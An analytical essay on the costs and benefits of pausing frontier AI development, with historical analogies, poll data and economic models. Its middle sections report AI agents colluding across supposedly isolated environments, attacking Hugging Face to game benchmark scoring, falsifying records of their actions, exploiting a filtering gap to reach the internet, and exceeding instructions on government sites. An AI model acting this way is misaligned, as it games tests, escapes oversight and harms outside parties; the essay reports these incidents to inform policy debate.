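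Four weeks of lost work cannot explain an effect that large. If a firm is worth 12 times its yearly profit, 8.7% of its value is slightly more than a year's profit. A four-week ban could not cost that much even if the firm earned nothing while it lasted. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules to come. The estimate may also reflect something else that happened to those firms in April 2023. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) suggested that the ban might be the strongest evidence so far of the technology's transformative impact on business, which is hard to reconcile with the GitHub results.

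The findings about financial analysts are easier to interpret because the researchers measured both AI use and output. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the published version of the work, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts also used AI less during the ban.

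### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive that day ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

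The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which had found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. On 1 July, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the White House had cleared both models and that access was returning.

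Most customers probably went back to what they had used the week before. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business process around it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter, which began on the day of Ticong's report. The interruption may have slowed that growth, but any lasting damage was too small to stop it.

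The outcome could have been much worse with an older model. A company that had spent a year testing its software with one model would have to repeat much of that work with another, and the directive gave no notice. A narrow order can also affect customers it doesn't target. The government restricted access for foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

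OpenAI's halts in 2026 are closer to what advocates of a pause have in mind, because the company stopped training but kept selling its products. The first halt came immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

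Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI said its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The higher figure is 0.03% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed to spending on compute in 2026.

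In the long run, the new monitoring may take more computing power away from research than a four-week pause, which takes up about 8% of a year. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If monitored inference made up two fifths of a laboratory's research compute, the monitoring would use the equivalent of about 8% of that compute every year.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing its next flagship model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra could carry out the most serious kinds of cyberattack without human help. It paused internal work involving the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development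 until it had the right safeguards.

The delay was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after that announcement. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). By then, the shortage of computing power was limiting commercial use more visibly than the summer's pause had.

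The second pause began on 25 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, describes the incident that led to it. Five days earlier, an agent doing an information-retrieval task had found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its newest models and any inference in which they used tools. It decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one.

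The newspaper reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for developers were unaffected. The article misdates OpenAI's August document, so its smaller details may also be wrong. But Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same basic cause, a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

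Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November.

These dates fit the earlier worked example but hardly test it. If progress continued at a fifth of its normal rate during a four-week halt to all training, customers would end up a little over three weeks behind. If the supply of finished models lasted a month, the shortfall would only begin at about the time training resumed. Large improvements come months apart and at irregular intervals, so outsiders would find a three-week delay almost impossible to detect. GPT-6.2 might have appeared in October without the pause. OpenAI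 also had other work to continue, and a company can often rearrange its schedule to absorb a few lost weeks.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's halt applies to an earlier stage, the start of pretraining. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend its six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. By the end of November, the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

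A delay of this kind can affect products before any model is late, because it changes what employees work on. After its models escaped from test environments run by outside partners, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, according to 北京商报. New features will probably arrive more slowly as a result, though many business customers may find the added security worth the wait.

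Customers will begin to notice the missing pretraining around June 2027, but even then it will be hard to say why a model is late, because Anthropic has also held back other new models, one of them from full internal use. Investors did not appear alarmed, and the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

The effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research will be harder still to detect. Häggström's simple calculation of the greatest possible effect assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days over six generations of models. Customers would get the first successor two weeks late and the sixth twelve weeks late. The real delay should be much smaller, since research continues during the wait.

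### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Advocates of an AI pause often point to the halt that molecular biologists imposed on themselves in 1974. The year before, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had shown how to cut genes out of one organism and make them work in bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

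Almost all scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. The moratorium had lasted seven months. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into formal guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

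Commercial preparations continued during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and the company announced in September 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria. American regulators approved the insulin in October 1982, more than eight years after Berg's letter.

Even if the moratorium had delayed every later step by its full seven months, it would account for only about 7% of that time. The true delay was probably smaller, because the letter did not cover most genetic engineering. The halt did not prevent a successful industry, but AI products reach customers much faster. If a model takes three months to train and another four to release, a seven-month halt would last as long as the whole process, while a halt of 7% would last about two weeks.

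The rules that followed the moratorium probably affected products more than the moratorium itself did. They required such strict containment for work with human DNA that Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, one of Genentech's rivals, took its insulin experiments to a British military laboratory at Porton Down in 1978. Genentech's partners avoided this requirement by building the insulin gene from chemicals. Restrictions could therefore help a company whose method avoided them, much as a ban on pretraining could help an AI laboratory that was good at reinforcement learning.

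### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved its last genetically modified plants under the old rules in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain. Applications stalled, although no law imposed a moratorium. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of Bt11, a modified sweetcorn.

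Genetically modified crops approved before the moratorium stayed legal. European livestock farmers kept buying modified soybeans from the Americas for feed, and Spanish farmers planted about 58,000 hectares of modified maize in 2004, more than twice as much as in 1998. Adoption of existing products grew during the halt, as it probably would during a pause in AI training. Sales of modified food fell, but the moratorium does not explain the whole decline, because supermarkets had begun removing modified ingredients from their own brands in response to shoppers' fears.

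American maize exporters lost most of their European market even though the EU had approved several of their varieties. Grain handlers mixed the harvests of many farms, so one unapproved variety could make a whole shipment illegal. American officials put the loss at about $300 million a year. Similarly, Anthropic's American customers lost their access in June 2026 because of an order about foreign nationals.

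While the EU delayed its own market for modified crops, farmers in the Americas and Asia kept planting more of them. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, counted 27.8 million hectares worldwide in 1998 and 81 million in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that it had caused undue delay.

European research also suffered, although the halt applied only to approvals. A 2003 report by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. Of the private companies that answered its survey, 61% had cancelled research projects on modified organisms, citing the unclear legal situation and consumers' hostility. Europe did not catch up after 2004. The next approval of a crop for planting came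 in 2010, for a starch potato called Amflora, and its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later.

### Halts on research and halts on sale

Halts on sales affected customers within hours or days, while OpenAI could stop training for four weeks without interrupting any service. This agrees with the worked example. But customers in Italy had other AI tools, Anthropic's customers had older Claude models, and European farmers had crop varieties that were already approved. A general ban on deploying frontier models would leave customers with fewer substitutes, so its effects would probably be larger than the mild ones measured in Italy.

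The European case also shows the limits of the worked example's assumption that laboratories would keep training during a ban on releases, then offer customers everything they had missed. That is reasonable for a ban of three weeks or six months. Over several years, companies that cannot sell new products lose their reason to develop them, and the delay becomes partly permanent. AI laboratories would have a stronger incentive to continue than seed companies did, because they could use unreleased models in their own research, which seed companies could not do with an unapproved crop. But they would also have to pay for far more expensive research without the revenue from new models.

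The conditions for restarting work can last longer than the halt itself. Biologists worked under containment rules for years after a seven-month moratorium, and OpenAI now pays for monitoring that it did not need before its two-week pause. An estimate of an AI moratorium's commercial cost should therefore include the requirements that would replace it. Those requirements could easily delay products more than a short halt would, but they could also make cautious customers such as hospitals more willing to buy.

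None of these cases closely resembles a long, general halt in AI. OpenAI's four-week pause was much shorter than the typical release lag, and its rivals were free to continue. Companies that pause voluntarily may also choose times when pausing disrupts their business little. The biologists' moratorium covered a whole field worldwide, but it came before the industry had products or revenue. Europe's halt lasted long enough to change what companies developed, but it covered only one region, and many European consumers did not want the products anyway.

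Anthropic's delay could become a better test if the company extends it. A gap of four months or more between pretraining runs would be long enough for customers to see a difference, and economists could compare Anthropic's releases and sales with those of competitors that kept training. This comparison would not show how customers would behave if every company had stopped.

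## What a pause could buy for safety

Advocates of a pause accept later products because they expect developers to use the delay to make AI safer. Their case rests on four claims:

1. AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for aligning and overseeing AI.
2. The resulting harm could be severe, and perhaps irreversible.
3. Researchers could narrow the gap if they had more time.
4. Competition stops any one company from taking that time alone.

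If all four are true, there is a good case for a delay that binds every leading developer. How long it should last depends mainly on how bad the harm could be and how quickly research would make it less likely.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he was convinced that developers should slow down.

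Amodei believes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. METR's work at Anthropic supports the claim of a speed-up, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain. AI assistance has plausibly benefited capabilities more than safety research so far, which would widen the safety gap. AI can help with both, but AI agents work best when they have a clear score to improve, and a model's coding is much easier to score than its trustworthiness.

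The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

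Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

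Amodei's description of the targets as "unrelated to the task at hand" is a little misleading, since the agents were trying to improve their scores. But METR's account is worrying in another way, because faulty test questions and a gap in their isolation were enough to lead the agents to cooperate and attack others without being told to.

The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls. The exact counts could be somewhat wrong, but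 the main finding rests on more than a thousand transcripts and would be hard to dismiss.

The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Altman called it OpenAI's single biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

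The incident is strong evidence that oversight at a leading laboratory was inadequate in July, but weaker evidence that the gap keeps growing. In July, agents cooperated for more than two days before the attack began. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of a single agent's escape. The September case was much simpler, but oversight had clearly improved by then.

### How bad the harm could be

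A botnet of the kind Amodei describes would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it. Scher and colleagues are more concerned about AI that permanently disempowers humanity. No experiment can establish how likely that is, so the evidence is mostly theory, smaller failures and expert opinion.

In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 10% or higher. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that most of them were academics with no company affiliation, so they were unlikely to be answering this way to promote AI companies. But knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, so the figure is best read as a sign that the fear is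 common among experts.

Even a substantial risk justifies a delay only if the delay reduces it enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, wrote in a personal capacity, weighs that reduction against the harms a safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, and the risk to humanity as a whole from dangers such as nuclear war at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

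Let r be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the delay, f the fraction of that risk that a year of safety work removes, and b the yearly background risk. To a close approximation, the delay is worthwhile if r × f is greater than b.

| Chance of AI catastrophe (r) | Fraction a year must remove, counting individual deaths (b = 0.75%) | Fraction a year must remove, counting threats to humanity (b = 0.1%) |
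|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 75% | 10% |

If the risk is 10%, even fairly slow safety research would justify a year's delay. If it is 1%, and the main concern is people alive today, the research would have to be extremely productive. People who agree about how fast alignment research moves can therefore disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently. The test assumes that everyone obeys the pause and that it ends at the right time. Under those ideal conditions, Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years is probably worthwhile. He also warns against requiring something close to proof of safety before lifting a pause, because the background risks continue during it.

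### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

A pause could give investigators time to find out why models misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants investigators to establish, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Large improvements at the frontier now come about 3.5 months apart, so a company could release a new model before anyone understood what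 had gone wrong with the previous one.

Developers could also use the time to prepare better arguments that a model is safe. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it is aligned with human intent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants outsiders to be able to check such work. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he proposed that AI projects publish nearly everything about how they train their models, a practice that competition now discourages. Carlsmith particularly emphasizes using AI systems for alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow.

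Nobody has measured how much a year of extra work would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The available evidence concerns smaller problems, such as METR's investigation at OpenAI, where more time and stronger models both helped. The investigators planned to spend two days there but went back twice, which gave them a more complete set of transcripts and let them correct mistakes. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word that appeared often in the agents' messages was an agent's name, not a stage of a project as they had thought. They also used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, without which three people could hardly have covered so much material.

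Anthropic's record also supports this, since the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues after moving staff to that work. But it is much easier to check whether a security issue has been fixed than whether a model would behave well once it could do serious damage, so progress on security is only weak evidence about progress on model behavior.

It is also doubtful that the leading proposals would gain as much time as Amodei wants. The estimates below come from different models and measure delays to different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

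| Measure | Estimated time gained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models in AI research | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | About 4 months | Gould and Bostock |
| Halt by the United States alone | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| US–China halt without global enforcement | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |

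The 60-day wait would provide about a third of the shorter period Amodei mentions. His other proposals, particularly the power to block unsafe training, would have to provide the rest.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that a pause could make alignment research worse. Researchers make progress by trying a method, observing the result and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and Belrose considered much of their theoretical work from that period a failure. Belrose also thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, so it might be impossible to stop one and advance the other.

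Amodei used to object on very similar grounds, but he now replies that the models have changed. The agents in the July incident deceived, cooperated and broke rules without anyone contriving a scenario. Researchers could study failures like these for a long time before they ran out of useful experiments.

A pause also need not keep researchers at one level of capability the whole time. Carlsmith prefers a system in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new stage. Researchers would get stronger models in steps, with time to study each one. He wants any such system to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

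The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make alignment research harder. Its limits on further training of existing models would cover many alignment experiments, because developers align models largely through post-training. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions, but researchers would have to wait for them.

Belrose's objection is still a good one against a very long halt, since some failures may appear only in models that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only at advanced levels of capability. But they expect that humanity could not recover from a failure at those levels, so they do not want developers to learn by building such models.

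Some of this disagreement shrinks when people discuss it at length. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it exchanged and revised their arguments privately, and each convinced the other on many points. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for them.

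### Whether one company could take the time alone

Many people at the labs believe competition prevents them from slowing down. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another signatory commented that the effort will work only if it is international.

Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less hopeless than this. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If extinction is worth 0 and winning outright is worth 1, rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5. Holding back too is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side dominates, so it is the better choice if that world is worth more than 56% as much as winning. If the rival rushes, however, it is better to rush too. In the model by Roussel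 and colleagues, each side's best choice also depends on what the other does, over part of the model's range. Whether competition forces everyone to race therefore depends partly on whether they believe it does.

In the autumn of 2026, a related debate began over whether a worried company or employee should follow SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander opposed it and wanted to keep a fallback in which the more safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make the strongest model safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that in practice this amounts to racing because you think you are the good guys.

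Alexander's position is more moderate than that suggests. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but concedes that the practical differences are smaller than they first seem.

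*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company publicly stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if no one else pauses. Competition is a much weaker objection to a trial like this than to a permanent stop. The proposal's weakness, as Irving acknowledges, is that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

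Irving's plan would put more people to work on existing products, so a company's services might improve faster at first. Under Alexander's fallback, companies would build the most capable models but delay releasing them to customers for as long as competition allowed.

### Slower progress or a full stop

Amodei wants slower progress because he believes people can build AI safely. In his November essay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and that the right choices can make it very small. Kokotajlo also wants AI research to continue, with steady progress each year under a deal with China.

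Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough and developers "need to stop the car". He also rejects Amodei's wish to wait longer only if competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Scher and colleagues want a global halt that could last for decades. They consider tight regulation inadequate because regulators, like the companies, do not know how to align advanced AI.

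Both sides expect AI to become dangerous if developers continue as they are. They disagree about whether each generation of models will teach researchers enough to make the next one safe. Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog near a cliff, where slowing down helps only if it lets the driver see the edge in time. Amodei thinks a slowdown would let developers see the danger in time, and current models do give researchers more to study than those of 2023. But no one can say how much warning there would be.

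This uncertainty leads some people to favour stopping. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a stop is unlikely to last extremely long. "Minuscule" seems too strong. About 60 million people die each year, and if safe superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, a needless ten-year delay would also be a catastrophe. Grace's comparison is more persuasive for a delay of a year or two.

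### Time for laws and workers

A pause could also help people who are not worried about extinction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time a law that takes two years to pass is in place, AI will be able to do tasks about 100 times as long as it could when legislators began. A six-month pause would not solve this problem, but it could give legislators time to finish a bill they had already drafted.

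The argument that a pause would protect jobs is weaker, at least for a halt to training. Employers could keep automating work with existing models, and chips freed by the pause might make that cheaper. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch says he fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. A frontier moratorium might not help him, since even the draft treaty could exempt training runs for self-driving vehicles. It would mainly protect people whose work can be automated only by models more capable than those already on sale.

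### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The clearest recent evidence comes from a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A separate Pew survey (2026) covered concern and jobs. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes two questions about slowing down.

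| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | Speed of AI development in the United States | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing… | Too quickly 63%, at about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" | More concerned than excited 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
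| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Whether AI "will lead to" more or fewer jobs in the United States within 20 years | Fewer jobs 71%, not sure 14%, little difference 10%, more jobs 5% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 (Public Citizen) | Whether AI development needs to slow down | Agree 66% |
| YouGov, August 2023 (Public Citizen) | Preference on the speed of AI development | Prefer slowing down 72% |

These views predate the events of 2026. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share saying AI is moving too fast was almost the same in February and September 2026, before and after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay. The two polls offered slightly different answer options, which could hide a small change.

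Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) in the September poll said that AI is developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which politicians often give as the reason not to slow down.

But none of the questions in the table covers a moratorium or mentions the possible downsides of a slowdown. People can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a law that delays a medical tool or lets Chinese companies catch up. People also tend to agree more when they are given a single statement, as they apparently were in the Ipsos question, than when they are offered a choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, comes closest to addressing the dispute between Amodei and Häggström. The poll found that Americans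 want to slow AI development but not stop it.

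## What a pause would cost

Even if every developer in the world complied, a pause would delay whatever good the next models would have done. Critics add that an American moratorium might be illegal, that it could strengthen those who already hold power, and that it would do nothing about the harm existing products cause.

### Benefits delayed and benefits stopped

In 2023, John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings. He expected AI to help with drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, and in ways nobody could foresee. He argued that a government halt would inevitably delay these benefits. He was particularly concerned about delaying language models that could improve teaching and widen access to legal services.

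During a halt to training, people would keep the tutoring and legal tools they already use, but better ones would arrive later, by about three months in the worked example of a six-month halt to pretraining. Much scientific AI would be unaffected, because models that predict protein structures or the weather are far smaller than frontier language models. Even the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves research on applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted. But that exemption protects less research than it would have in 2023, because scientists increasingly use general-purpose models too.

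Even a short delay matters in medicine, although new drugs spend years in clinical trials. If a discovery comes three months late and the trials take as long as ever, patients get the drug three months late. If the drug would save 100,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to 25,000 more deaths, though nobody would notice them for a decade.

Stopping existing products would be much worse than delaying new models. Suppose the benefit people get from AI would double every year, with wider use and better models contributing equally. If models are three months behind schedule, the benefit is about 8% lower than it would have been. If a government switches the products off, the loss is 100%, about 12 times as much. Villasenor's argument is therefore strongest against Yudkowsky's shutdown or a ban on deployment, and fairly weak against the six-month training pause he was criticising. However, the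 loss from delayed models could last much longer if developers never caught up.

A pause would also lose some safety benefits. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, a company might want next year's model to find the security holes that criminals can already exploit with this year's model.

Villasenor also describes a "What Next?" problem. As a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it, and companies would struggle to plan their hiring, research and products. Legal uncertainty can discourage innovation. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. An AI company facing a six-month pause has less reason to abandon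 its plans than a supplier facing open-ended liability, but only if it believes the pause will end on schedule.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have tried to weigh such losses against the chance of a catastrophe. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

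δ × v ≤ g

In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and Jones puts consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, society should start using it only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. If the risk is 2%, society should shut the AI down immediately.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long society should run it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, but there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling no matter how much people consume, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption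 up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks. He avoids this problem in his second model by calculating how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI. In that model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
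|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows of the table, greater wealth alone justifies little risk, even if the wealth is infinite. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are then trading one chance of dying against another. The strongest case against delay therefore depends on AI doubling life expectancy through medicine, which no current product comes close to doing.

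Jones models the choice of whether to accept a risk, but leaves out the option of waiting while safety work reduces it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds that option, and under the corrected code a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse, and they should accept less risk than the limits in the table.

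### Acemoglu and Lensman on adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They assume that:

- the new technology improves faster than the old one
- there is a 20% chance that it will lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse, and the disaster would take 20 years to appear on average
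- the damage grows with the technology's capability
- half of the industries using it when disaster strikes cannot switch back

In one economic model, society learns by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In an example where the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every industry. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it also makes a disaster more damaging. Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

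Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is a good one for caution about irreversible uses, but a poor one for a short training pause. Using their numbers, six months without a disaster would reduce the estimated probability of one only from 20% to 19.6%. A training pause would also let existing products spread into the industries where, according to their model, adoption should wait. They suggest restricting the technology in the industries with the greatest potential for harm while others use it freely.

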